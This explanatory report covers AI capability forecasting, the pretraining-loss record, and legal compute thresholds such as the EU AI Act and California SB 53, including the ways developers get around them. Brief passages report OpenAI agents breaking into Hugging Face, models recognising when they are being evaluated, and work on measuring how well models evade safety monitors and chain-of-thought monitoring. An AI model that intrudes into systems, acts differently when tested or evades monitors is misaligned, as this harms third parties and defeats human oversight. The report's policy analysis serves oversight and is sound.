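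Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much of the progress in open-weight models, which anyone can download, does not show up in their pretraining loss. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same base-model perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The result was about the same whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text. Someone tracking only pretraining loss would therefore have missed roughly half of the progress in these models, though Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

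Yudkowsky said of OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. That is too sweeping for ordinary benchmarks, since Finnveden had linked scores to loss in 2020, but it seems fair for abilities such as producing new mathematics, because there were no scores from small models to extrapolate.

### Tokenizers and a small test set

Some of the flat stretch in OpenAI's record could be a measurement effect. OpenAI introduced a new tokenizer with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for it. The loss is an average per token, so it depends on how long the tokens are. If the old tokenizer cuts a passage into 1,000 tokens and a model has an average loss of 0.90 per token, the total loss is 900. If the new tokenizer cuts the same passage into 900 longer tokens, a model that predicts the whole passage equally well has a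 loss of 1.00 per token, which looks worse. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove the problem.

An uncorrected change of this kind could have hidden some improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It could explain the fall in 2026 only if OpenAI had later switched to shorter tokens.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI says the test set is small. Since every model predicted the same code, an unusually easy or difficult sample would shift all the results in the same direction, distorting the level of the curve more than its trend. However, one company's code may not represent text in general. A pure artefact is less likely because Anthropic's loss, measured on different data, also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, according to Techkoll,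 though less clearly than OpenAI's.

### Possible causes of the faster fall

OpenAI has not said publicly what caused the acceleration. With constant growth in compute, a scaling law would predict a slowdown, because equal percentage cuts in the reducible loss get smaller in absolute terms each year. A steeper fall requires faster growth in compute, better methods or data, or some combination. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) wished for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would separate the effect of compute from that of other factors.

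*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, offers a fairly mundane explanation. Many people believed that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of improvements and then used computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. gw does not claim that this is definitely true, only that other explanations should have to be more convincing.

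The dates are consistent with this explanation, and so is the comparison with Anthropic, whose loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was relatively flat. If the explanation is right, OpenAI was partly catching up during the steep decline, which will not continue at the same rate. The loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year over the roughly three and a half years from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, which is twice the slow rate and about a quarter of the fast one.

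The next models will help settle the question. The loss would fall from 0.76 into Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 in about five months at the fast rate, about a year and a half at the average rate, and almost three years at the slow rate. Pachocki's forecast about ability will be harder to check, because "transformative" does not specify what a model at that level should be able to do.

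## Training-compute thresholds for dangerous capabilities

A compute threshold turns a forecast based on training compute into a legal rule. Lawmakers set a number of operations, and anyone who uses more than that to train a model takes on extra duties, whatever the model can do. The European Union chose 10²⁵ operations and California chose 10²⁶. If developers find a better architecture, better data or a better way of using a trained model, models below the threshold may have dangerous abilities.

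### Thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) calls this the most concrete threshold regime now in force. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. Developers can argue that their model is an exception, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold.

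California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to disclose safety information but doesn't set a minimum level of safety for models. It applies to "frontier developers", which the National Law Review describes as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a transparency report when they release such a model and report safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, normally every three months, send the state an assessment of the risks from using their models. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, a catastrophic risk is one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

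New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier AI laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) says that SB 53 inspired both.

South Korea's position is less clear. Its AI Basic Act and implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026. The law firm Cooley (2026) reports that the government's notice for the decree set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, with duties to manage risks and protect users. But Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* says that the signed decree left out the draft's safety provisions. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* gives the threshold as 10²⁶ operations per second, which confuses a total with a speed. Reaching that speed would take about 300 billion GPUs, each running as fast as those that trained DeepSeek-V3.

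| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | more than 10²⁵ | In force |
| California SB 53 | more than 10²⁶ | In force |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | at least 10²⁶ | Act in force, but accounts of the final decree conflict |
| US Executive Order 14110 | more than 10²⁶ | Revoked in January 2025 |

The US has no federal compute threshold in force. A draft bill written by Anthropic, which was circulating in Congress in October 2026, would set one at 10²⁵ operations. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

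### What counts towards the total

When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining took 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI, so it hardly mattered how a law treated the rest. Later stages of training now take a larger share. California's SB 53 counts compute from the original run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

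Compute is harder to count for distilled models. Suppose a developer trains a small model with 30 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. A larger model with 100 billion active parameters generated one trillion of those tokens, which took another 2 × 10²³ operations at two per parameter per token. The EU AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but the total is still only 2 × 10²⁴. The small model is therefore below both thresholds, although it was trained partly on the output of a model that may be above them.

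How developers count operations also matters near a threshold. The formula C = 6ND omits the comparisons between tokens, which can raise a transformer's total to more than three times the formula's estimate when texts are very long. A developer using the formula could therefore estimate a run of 10²⁶ operations at about 3 × 10²⁵.

The precision of the arithmetic can make a similar difference. Chips perform more 8-bit operations per second than 16-bit ones, but SB 53 counts all integer and floating-point operations equally. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on LessWrong, puts the ratio of 8-bit to 16-bit speed at 2 for older Nvidia chips and 4.4 for the company's Rubin chips. A Rubin cluster that could complete 8 × 10²⁵ operations in 16-bit arithmetic, which is below California's threshold, could therefore complete about 3.5 × 10²⁶ in 8-bit arithmetic in the same time, which is well above it.

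### What a threshold assumes about architecture

Compute thresholds avoid the most obvious problem with parameter counts, which is that they include experts that are idle on a given token. A threshold based on total parameters would have treated DeepSeek-V3, which has many such experts, as larger than Llama 3.1 405B, even though the Llama model does about 11 times as much computation per token.

A fixed number of training operations corresponds to a fixed level of capability only if architecture, data and training methods stay the same. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations therefore corresponds to the capability of a model trained with that many operations using the methods of a particular year.

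Models covered earlier show how much the compute needed for a given capability depends on the year. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train, twice the EU's threshold. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months later, took less than a sixth as many and scored about 7 points higher on Epoch AI's capabilities index. DeepSeek-R1, which is DeepSeek-V3 with further training in reasoning, scored about as well as GPT-4.5, which had ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, or about 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Even if the further training had doubled DeepSeek-V3's total, DeepSeek-R1 would have stayed below the EU's threshold, while GPT-4.5 was above California's.

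### How quickly a fixed threshold erodes

If methods become g times as efficient each year, an ability that takes T₀ operations today will take

T₀ / g^t

operations after t years. The requirement falls tenfold in log 10 / log g years. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. The table starts with an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Time until 10²⁵ operations are enough | Operations needed after three years |
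|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 10 times | 1.0 year | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

The last row is hard to believe as a forecast because it uses the highest catch-up rate. But even at a catch-up rate of 3x a year, California's threshold would need to fall to the EU's level within about two years to keep covering the same abilities.

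Falling prices add to the problem. In an older projection, CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated that better methods and cheaper hardware would together cut the cost of training a model of a given ability about a thousandfold in five years, or by a factor of about 4 each year. Cheaper hardware does not reduce the number of operations an ability requires, but it lets more developers afford them.

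As training compute grows, more models pass any fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to deal with many models or keep raising the threshold.

Regulators are therefore under pressure to move the threshold in both directions. They have to lower it as methods improve if it is to keep covering a given dangerous ability, but raise it as compute grows if it is to keep covering only the few most advanced developers. The right choice depends on whether the law is meant to track danger or leadership in the field, since these aims require different thresholds once dangerous abilities are no longer confined to the leading models.

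### Claude models below 10²⁶ operations

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Many took considerably fewer. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated the compute, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news article. The figures include reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion of the disclosure.

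This is direct evidence that California's threshold misses some highly capable models. Anthropic may still be a frontier developer under SB 53, because one model above the threshold is enough, and Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest models probably exceed it. But developers must publish transparency reports only for models above the threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. McCandlish also said that the rules did not cover this incident because they relied on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations alone.

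California's legislature had foreseen gaps of this kind. SB 53, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation. It also requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year. The department can only recommend changes to the legislature, whereas the European Commission can on its own designate a model below the EU's threshold.

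Anthropic called a threshold of 10²⁶ operations a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026, it has proposed 10²⁵ for models from large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do and so has more models between the two thresholds.

Sacks argued on 30 November that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would raise costs for smaller developers and so help their better-funded rivals. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakens this comparison. The very largest models may use 10²⁷ operations, but some models that advanced the frontier used less than a tenth of that.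 He could still be right about costs, depending on which duties a law places on developers with large models but little revenue.

The disclosure does not show that a small company could have built the same models. The compute total for a training run excludes the experiments that led to it, and Anthropic can afford a great many of those. A company with very large computing resources can therefore have a small final run. SB 53 partly distinguishes such companies from small ones by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with high revenue.

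### Compute used after training

None of the thresholds that Ansari examined in the EU, the US and the UK includes test-time compute. A developer can therefore release a model below the threshold, and a user can later get much better results from it by allowing longer reasoning or more attempts.

Ansari cites work by Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos on four ways to get around a training-compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller pretrained model, reuse parts of existing models, expand an already trained model, or use more test-time compute than would normally be economical. Only the last requires no extra training, so even a law that counted all training compute would not cover it.

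As an illustration, Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers immediately might require only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length. That hundredfold saving would be large compared with measured cases. For the board game Hex, Jones's results imply that replacing 99% of the training compute takes about 225 times as much search per move. For language models, the gain from DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1 was equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by at least 3.8. At that rate, an ability that had previously taken 10²⁶ operations would need about 2.6 × 10²⁵, which is below California's threshold but above the EU's.

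Adding test-time operations to the training total would hardly help, because the total would barely change. A million answers of 20,000 tokens each from DeepSeek-V3 take about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, or less than 0.05% of the model's training compute. Yet a million attempts at one problem, with a reliable way to recognise success, could achieve far more than a single attempt.

### The case for a first filter

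Defenders of thresholds use compute to decide which models need closer scrutiny, not to measure how dangerous they are. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that crossing a threshold should trigger steps such as testing the model and assessing its risks. The test results can then help determine which safety measures the developer needs. On this view, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some testing and paperwork, which is tolerable if there are few such models.

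Training compute is a practical basis for thresholds because a developer can estimate it from the planned number of parameters and training tokens before training begins, when there is no model to test. This early notice gives the developer and the regulator time to prepare.

Large training runs are also hard to hide. At the speed DeepSeek achieved with DeepSeek-V3, 10²⁶ operations would take about 34,000 GPUs running for 100 days. At $2 per GPU-hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed, the run would cost about $160 million, so universities and most start-ups are exempt without having to prove anything. A run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 3,400 GPUs over the same period and cost about $16 million, which most developers still could not afford but many well-funded ones could.

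California wrote similar reasons into its criteria for reviewing and revising the law's definitions. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as published by Public.Law, developers should if possible be able to tell before training whether the law will apply to them, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer.

The Claude disclosure casts doubt on the last of these advantages. AI companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, and outside estimates of Anthropic's were generally too high. Nesov had guessed that one generation of Anthropic's Opus models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and, after the disclosure, considered a version with a quarter as much compute. An outsider who relied on the first estimate would have wrongly placed those models above California's threshold. A regulator with access to company records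 or data-centre logs could estimate training compute more accurately, but outsiders cannot reliably infer it from a model's speed and price.

Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators update thresholds and combine them with other measures as the technology and the market change. Updates answer the objection that methods improve, if they come quickly enough. If efficiency triples each year, a threshold revised annually would be up to three times too high just before each revision. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, the threshold would be up to ten times too high, which is the ratio between California's threshold and the EU's.

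### Hooker's critique and the replies

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are shortsighted. As Ansari summarises her argument, the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and risk does not always rise with compute. Thresholds also don't account for improvements made after training, and much of a model's risk depends on how people use it.

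Later models support the claim that more training compute does not always make a model more capable. GPT-5 outscored GPT-4.5 although it very likely took less compute to train. The Claude disclosure also shows that total compute does not reliably identify the most capable models. The evidence about risk is weaker because general tests do not measure how much damage a model could do.

Defenders of thresholds usually accept much of this criticism and argue for a more limited use. Ansari reports that Pistillo and colleagues consider thresholds a practical tool for regulators but also want capability tests and monitoring after release. Erben and colleagues have proposed a method for defining, measuring and updating the EU's threshold, but it covers only training, and they acknowledge that enforcement for test-time compute remains an open problem. Ansari considers thresholds useful for identifying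 potentially capable models but says they cannot regulate what happens after training.

The two sides therefore disagree more about how many errors a filter can make and still be worth having than about whether compute measures danger. A filter can be useful even if compute tracks risk imperfectly, provided it catches nearly all the dangerous models without catching too many harmless ones. If a law applies its safety duties only to models above the threshold, a dangerous model below it is exempt, and further testing of the models above it cannot correct the mistake.

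By this standard, thresholds looked better in 2023 than they do now. The most capable models then also came from some of the largest training runs, so a high threshold could cover most of them. Since then, thresholds have more often missed capable models, which is the error that matters most, as happened with the Claude models and California's figure. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would cover more of these models, but also more harmless ones. It would still miss a model like DeepSeek-R1, whose performance depends on long reasoning.

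California may soon rely less on compute thresholds. In November 2026, the state recommended baseline safety standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). If the state adopts the standards in that form, developers that train models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations would no longer be exempt from safety requirements.

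### Whether scale-dependent improvements protect thresholds

The erosion calculation assumes that an efficiency gain is the same size for every developer. If the largest gains appear only in large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the switch from LSTMs to transformers, small developers benefit less, and a threshold might remain effective for longer.

Suppose training a model to have an ability takes 10²⁶ operations with an old design and 10²⁴ with a new one, a gain of 100. If the gain were the same at every scale, a developer using the new design with 2.6 × 10²¹ operations could match a model with the old design trained with 2.6 × 10²³. But if the scaling exponents differ as much as those for LSTMs and transformers, the gain at that budget is only 10, and the developer can match a model with the old design trained with 2.6 × 10²². Small developers would then be further behind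 the leaders than they would be with a constant gain.

Scale-dependence gives a threshold limited protection. The ability that used to take 10²⁶ operations now takes 10²⁴ whether or not the savings depend on scale, so anyone who knows the new method and has the compute for 10²⁴ operations can have it. At DeepSeek-V3's speed, that would take 340 GPUs for 100 days. Scale-dependence mainly protects against developers with much less compute.

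A better argument for durable thresholds is that estimates based on old designs or ever larger training runs can exaggerate how quickly a threshold erodes. In Gundlach and colleagues' example, the 63% yearly gain over LSTMs came only from building larger models. A regulator who mistook that gain for new progress would needlessly lower the threshold 11-fold over five years.

Comparisons at a fixed level of ability avoid this mistake, and they still show that the compute needed to reach that level is falling. DeepSeek-V3's advantage over GPT-4 is consistent with compute efficiency improving about threefold a year, although both models are transformers and DeepSeek-V3 was the smaller training run. Scale-dependence may explain part of the higher estimates, but a fixed threshold would still not stay safe for many years.

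Developers may also need a lot of compute to discover such improvements, but this delays small developers only while the methods stay secret. Once someone publishes a method that works in large runs, others can use it without repeating the experiments.

### Thresholds as a limit on training

Some proposals would ban training above a compute threshold instead of subjecting it to scrutiny. Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an international agreement under which countries would prohibit runs above a set amount of compute, gather AI chips into monitored data centres and verify one another's compliance. Training is easier to control than use, because a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train may run on only a few.

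An error is more serious under such an agreement, since regulators may not be testing the models that it permits. Barnett argues that as methods improve, the permitted amount of compute has to fall, and dangerous training runs eventually fit on clusters too small to monitor. Compute limits would probably become unworkable if a single consumer GPU were enough for a dangerous training run. Test-time compute might be easier to control if dangerous uses of it need large clusters, because inspectors would already be monitoring those. Barnett concludes that a pause lasting more than a few months would also require some restrictions on AI research.

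Plan A, a proposal discussed on LessWrong, would instead make advances in training methods public, on the reasoning that inspectors would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. Commenter backslashN worries that the Claude disclosure undermines this reasoning, because unmonitored clusters may already be, or may soon be, large enough to train dangerous models. Another commenter thinks the disclosure makes secret projects easier than assumed in the plan, so a pause could not last as long.

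Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. He supposes that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods make training three times as efficient. An equally capable model would then take 10²⁶ operations to train, or about 34,000 GPUs running for 100 days at DeepSeek-V3's speed. A cluster that large would be difficult to hide from inspectors, but if efficiency kept tripling every year, 3,400 GPUs would be enough about two years later.

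## Forecasting danger when the architecture may change

A developer can estimate training compute before a model exists, but the same compute produces a more capable model when methods improve. Other measures require at least a partly trained model. They include its pretraining loss, its combined score on many benchmarks, and direct tests of whether it can help someone do something dangerous. The table shows which improvements each measure reflects.

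| Measure | Better architecture or text | More reinforcement learning | More compute per answer | Available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No | Counts the operations but not the gain | No | Before training |
| Pretraining loss | Mostly | No | No | After pretraining |
| Combined benchmark index | Yes | Yes | Up to the budget tested | After training |
| Direct test of a dangerous ability | Yes | Yes | Up to the budget tested | After training |

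### Common limits based on loss

Pachocki's November 2026 essay, which published OpenAI's loss record, also proposed "common limits" on AI development. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the proposal in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Developers would agree on a series of limits, the first based on perplexity and other measurements. They would stay within the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

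Loss has a clear advantage over compute for this purpose. A more efficient architecture or better training text can keep a model under a compute threshold, but neither helps a developer avoid a limit on loss. Pachocki adds that loss would remain a useful measure no matter how much of the research AI does. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, posting as Tenobrus, who considers perplexity much better than compute alone because gains in compute efficiency seem to be a large part of the recent acceleration.

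Loss figures from different companies are not directly comparable, though. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. If a different tokenizer split the same text into 30% more tokens (an invented figure), GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would become 0.70, at the edge of the range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities. OpenAI employees replied that the essay was not a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenizers would not be hard. Each company also measures loss on its own text, so a shared limit would need a shared test set that no developer had trained on.

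Limiting models also lets research continue. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argues that developers would keep accumulating better methods during the pause, and anyone who stole those methods could abruptly end it. Stein-Perlman would rather cap compute or make companies wait before using new models.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December 2026, welcoming shared measures but listing three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. The most important is that loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, as the comparison of GPT-4o with o3 showed. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) also gives Kaplan's figures for o1 and GPT-4.5. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss of about 0.90, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137.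 A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on ability but not an upper bound. A regulator who wants to rule out a dangerous ability needs an upper bound. Even the lower bound may not carry over to a different architecture, since Tay and colleagues found very different reading scores in architectures with the same loss.

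Kaplan also warns that developers could game the measure by changing their training so that loss gets worse but the model does not. For example, a developer might leave text resembling the test set out of pretraining and teach the material later. Davidmanheim agrees that this would be easy to do deliberately, but thinks most other measures are easier to game.

A limit on loss that restricted only pretraining would also give companies a reason to start with smaller models and rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks in which a model earns rewards. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

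Alongside loss, Kaplan would track how capable fully trained models are, how well they can evade safety monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors working at the companies would check the figures, including those for models that the public cannot use. These measures could support a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it for AI research.

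A change in architecture can also invalidate tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. A chain-of-thought monitor depends on the model writing its reasoning as text. If a new architecture did more of that reasoning inside the network, the monitor would have less to read, and earlier test results would no longer show whether the monitor works.

### What a combined index can detect

A combined benchmark index could supply Kaplan's measure of ability after training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, explain how to build one from about 40 benchmarks and 200 models, few of which have taken all the same tests. Each model has a capability c, and each benchmark has a difficulty d and a slope k. An S-shaped curve relates them to the model's score. A standard curve of this kind is

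score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(c − d)))

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 2, a model with a capability of 3 scores 50% and one with 3.5 scores 73%. Models with capabilities of 6 and 7 both score above 99.7%, so a harder benchmark is needed to distinguish them. Fitting all the curves together puts old and new models on one scale even after the old tests have become too easy.

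The index uses only test results, so it requires no assumptions about architecture, data or training. But a single number, like average loss, can hide a missing or unusually strong skill. A model could gain a dangerous ability in biology without much change in an index based mostly on mathematics and programming. Developers can also train models for the benchmarks in the index.

A limit based on the index would also be imprecise. Epoch AI puts GPT-5.2 Pro at 155.1, with a range of 153.0 to 157.2. At the reasoning models' rate of 14 points a year, that range covers more than three months of progress.

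Ho and colleagues suggest using the index as an early warning of faster progress. In simulations, they could reliably detect a doubling of the rate within two to three months. But they simulated a single, sudden change, and real accelerations may be more gradual. The warning also comes only after the first faster-improving models exist.

An index can also be a step in a longer forecast. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways to forecast AI agents' benchmark scores. Some predict the score directly from compute or release date. Others first predict an intermediate measure, such as a combined score on many benchmarks or a rating based on human judgements, and then use it to predict the agent's score.

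Splitting the forecast this way may reduce how much of it has to be redone when the architecture changes. If a new design only makes training more efficient, the forecaster has to refit the relationship between compute and the intermediate measure but can keep the one between that measure and agents' scores. Reasoning models probably changed both relationships, since they improved much more at mathematics than at recalling facts.

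### Direct tests of dangerous abilities

A regulator worried about one particular ability can test for it directly. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes threat simulations, in which people simulate a substantial part of an attack. To assess the risk of biological weapons, for example, evaluators might ask novices to work through a core sequence of steps with and without access to a model. If 10% succeeded without it and 30% with it (invented figures), the model would have tripled their success rate.

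Such a result is valid for any architecture, but it arrives late and covers only the dangers that evaluators thought to test for. Pachocki does not know which abilities will come with the next fall in loss, and says that developers may not be testing for them today. The same essay predicts that models will more often recognise when they are being evaluated, so good behaviour in a test could be a poor guide to behaviour in use.

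The result also depends on how much computation the evaluators allow. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how AI agents' results changed with their token budgets. One test was The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

AISI had budgeted 2.5 million tokens per task in its smaller cyber tests. At that budget, every model would have failed The Last Ones, including those that could complete it with 12 times as many tokens. A forecaster who saw only the failures might have concluded that the ability was still some way off.

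A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. In cybersecurity and software engineering, AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly as the 0.7 to 1.0 power of the time a skilled person would take. A task ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. If token use scales up from The Last Ones at this rate, a 200-hour cyberattack might need 150 to 300 million tokens, although individual tasks vary a lot around the trend.

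The token budget also affects estimates of the time horizon. AISI used a strict definition, the length of cyber task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, this length was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

Newer models benefited more from large token budgets than older ones did, so the budget also changed the apparent speed of progress. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget. If that earlier trend were also 60% steeper at the larger budget, the horizon would double every 2.9 months and grow 17-fold in a year rather than about sixfold.

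Larger budgets help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an exploit. Cyberattacks are therefore among the dangers that tests with small budgets are most likely to miss. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, by contrast, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget.

To allow for this, AISI now tests models at several budgets and checks whether the results are still improving at the largest one. It is also developing ways to predict results at large budgets from runs with smaller ones. The full curve of results against budget helps forecasters because a new architecture can make tokens cheaper without improving the model. If $100 bought 2.5 million tokens today and 50 million after a change of design (invented prices), the time horizon available for $100 would rise from 2 hours to 14, even though the model's score at any fixed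 number of tokens would be the same as before.

### Adding a change of design to a forecast

These measurements describe models that already exist. Anyone forecasting an ability several years ahead still has to extend some trend and allow for the chance that a new design will break it. The simplest way to allow for a new design is to treat it as a jump in effective compute (operations multiplied by efficiency).

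The numbers in this example are invented. Effective compute grows tenfold a year, and a dangerous ability needs 10,000 times today's level. The trend alone gives four years, because 10⁴ = 10,000. Now add a 15% chance each year of a new design that brings a one-off tenfold gain. After three years, the trend has supplied a factor of 1,000, so a single gain is enough to reach 10,000. The chance of at least one gain by then is

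1 − 0.85³ = 0.39

The forecast therefore changes from "four years" to a 39% chance that the ability arrives within three years. There is also a 2% chance of two gains in the first two years, in which case it would arrive within two.

This calculation is wrong if the tenfold trend already includes past design changes, as long-run trends usually do. If similar jumps happened at the same rate in the past, they contributed an average of 0.15 orders of magnitude a year. That leaves 0.85 for ordinary progress, or about sevenfold growth a year. Three years of ordinary progress would then raise effective compute by a factor of about 350, and reaching 10,000 would take two jumps, which has only a 6% chance of happening.

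| Method | By year 2 | By year 3 | By year 4 | By year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold trend alone | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Tenfold trend plus new designs | 2% | 39% | 100% | 100% |
| Sevenfold trend plus new designs | 0% | 6% | 48% | 100% |

Counting the jumps twice raises the estimate for year three more than sixfold. The 39% is right only if the tenfold trend comes from a period without such jumps, for example from models that share an architecture and a way of answering. A forecaster who starts from a long-run trend should add only the gains expected beyond the historical average.

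The 15% is hard to estimate. If the transformer in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024 were the only comparable changes between 2012 and 2026, the rate was one every seven years, or about 14% a year. But two events are too few for a reliable rate, and the size of the gain also matters. Reasoning gave DeepSeek's models an estimated gain of at least 3.8-fold, which would bring the date forward by at least seven months if the trend is tenfold a year.

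A new design may also change the growth rate instead of adding a single gain. Suppose it appears after one year and doubles growth from one order of magnitude a year to two. The remaining three orders of magnitude then take a year and a half, so the ability arrives after two and a half years. If the design instead gave a one-off tenfold gain at the same point, the ability would arrive after three years.

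Some architecture changes are not equivalent to any multiple of the old design's compute. A model with a fixed-size memory cannot copy a long enough random text, however much compute its developer uses to train it, but a small transformer can. A forecaster who expects a change like that has to consider the particular ability it affects.

### Scale-dependent gains when compute is fixed

The worked forecast assumes that effective compute keeps growing at a steady rate. Some forecasters expect growth to speed up once AI systems do most AI research, even if the amount of hardware stays the same. They call this a software intelligence explosion. Tom Davidson of Forethought examines how scale-dependent improvements affect such forecasts. In Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, the central quantity is

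r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Research inputs include work by people and AI systems, as well as compute for experiments. In many models of AI progress, growth accelerates if r is above 1, because better algorithms lead to a more than proportional increase in further progress. If r is below 1, progress slows as improvements get harder to find.

Efficiency improvements that grow with scale can make r look too high. In Davidson's example, which uses made-up numbers, mixture of experts improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in small training runs and 4 in very large ones. Researchers who discover it and then increase their training compute a thousandfold will measure the larger gain. During a software intelligence explosion, compute would stay roughly fixed, so they would get only the smaller gain.

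Davidson shows how a company could correct for this, again with made-up numbers. The company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and better algorithms in 2026. Matching the newer model with the old algorithms would take 10²⁶ operations, so the measured gain is about 3.3-fold. To hold compute fixed, the company trains a model with the new algorithms and only 10²⁵ operations. Matching that model with the old algorithms would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a 2.5-fold gain.

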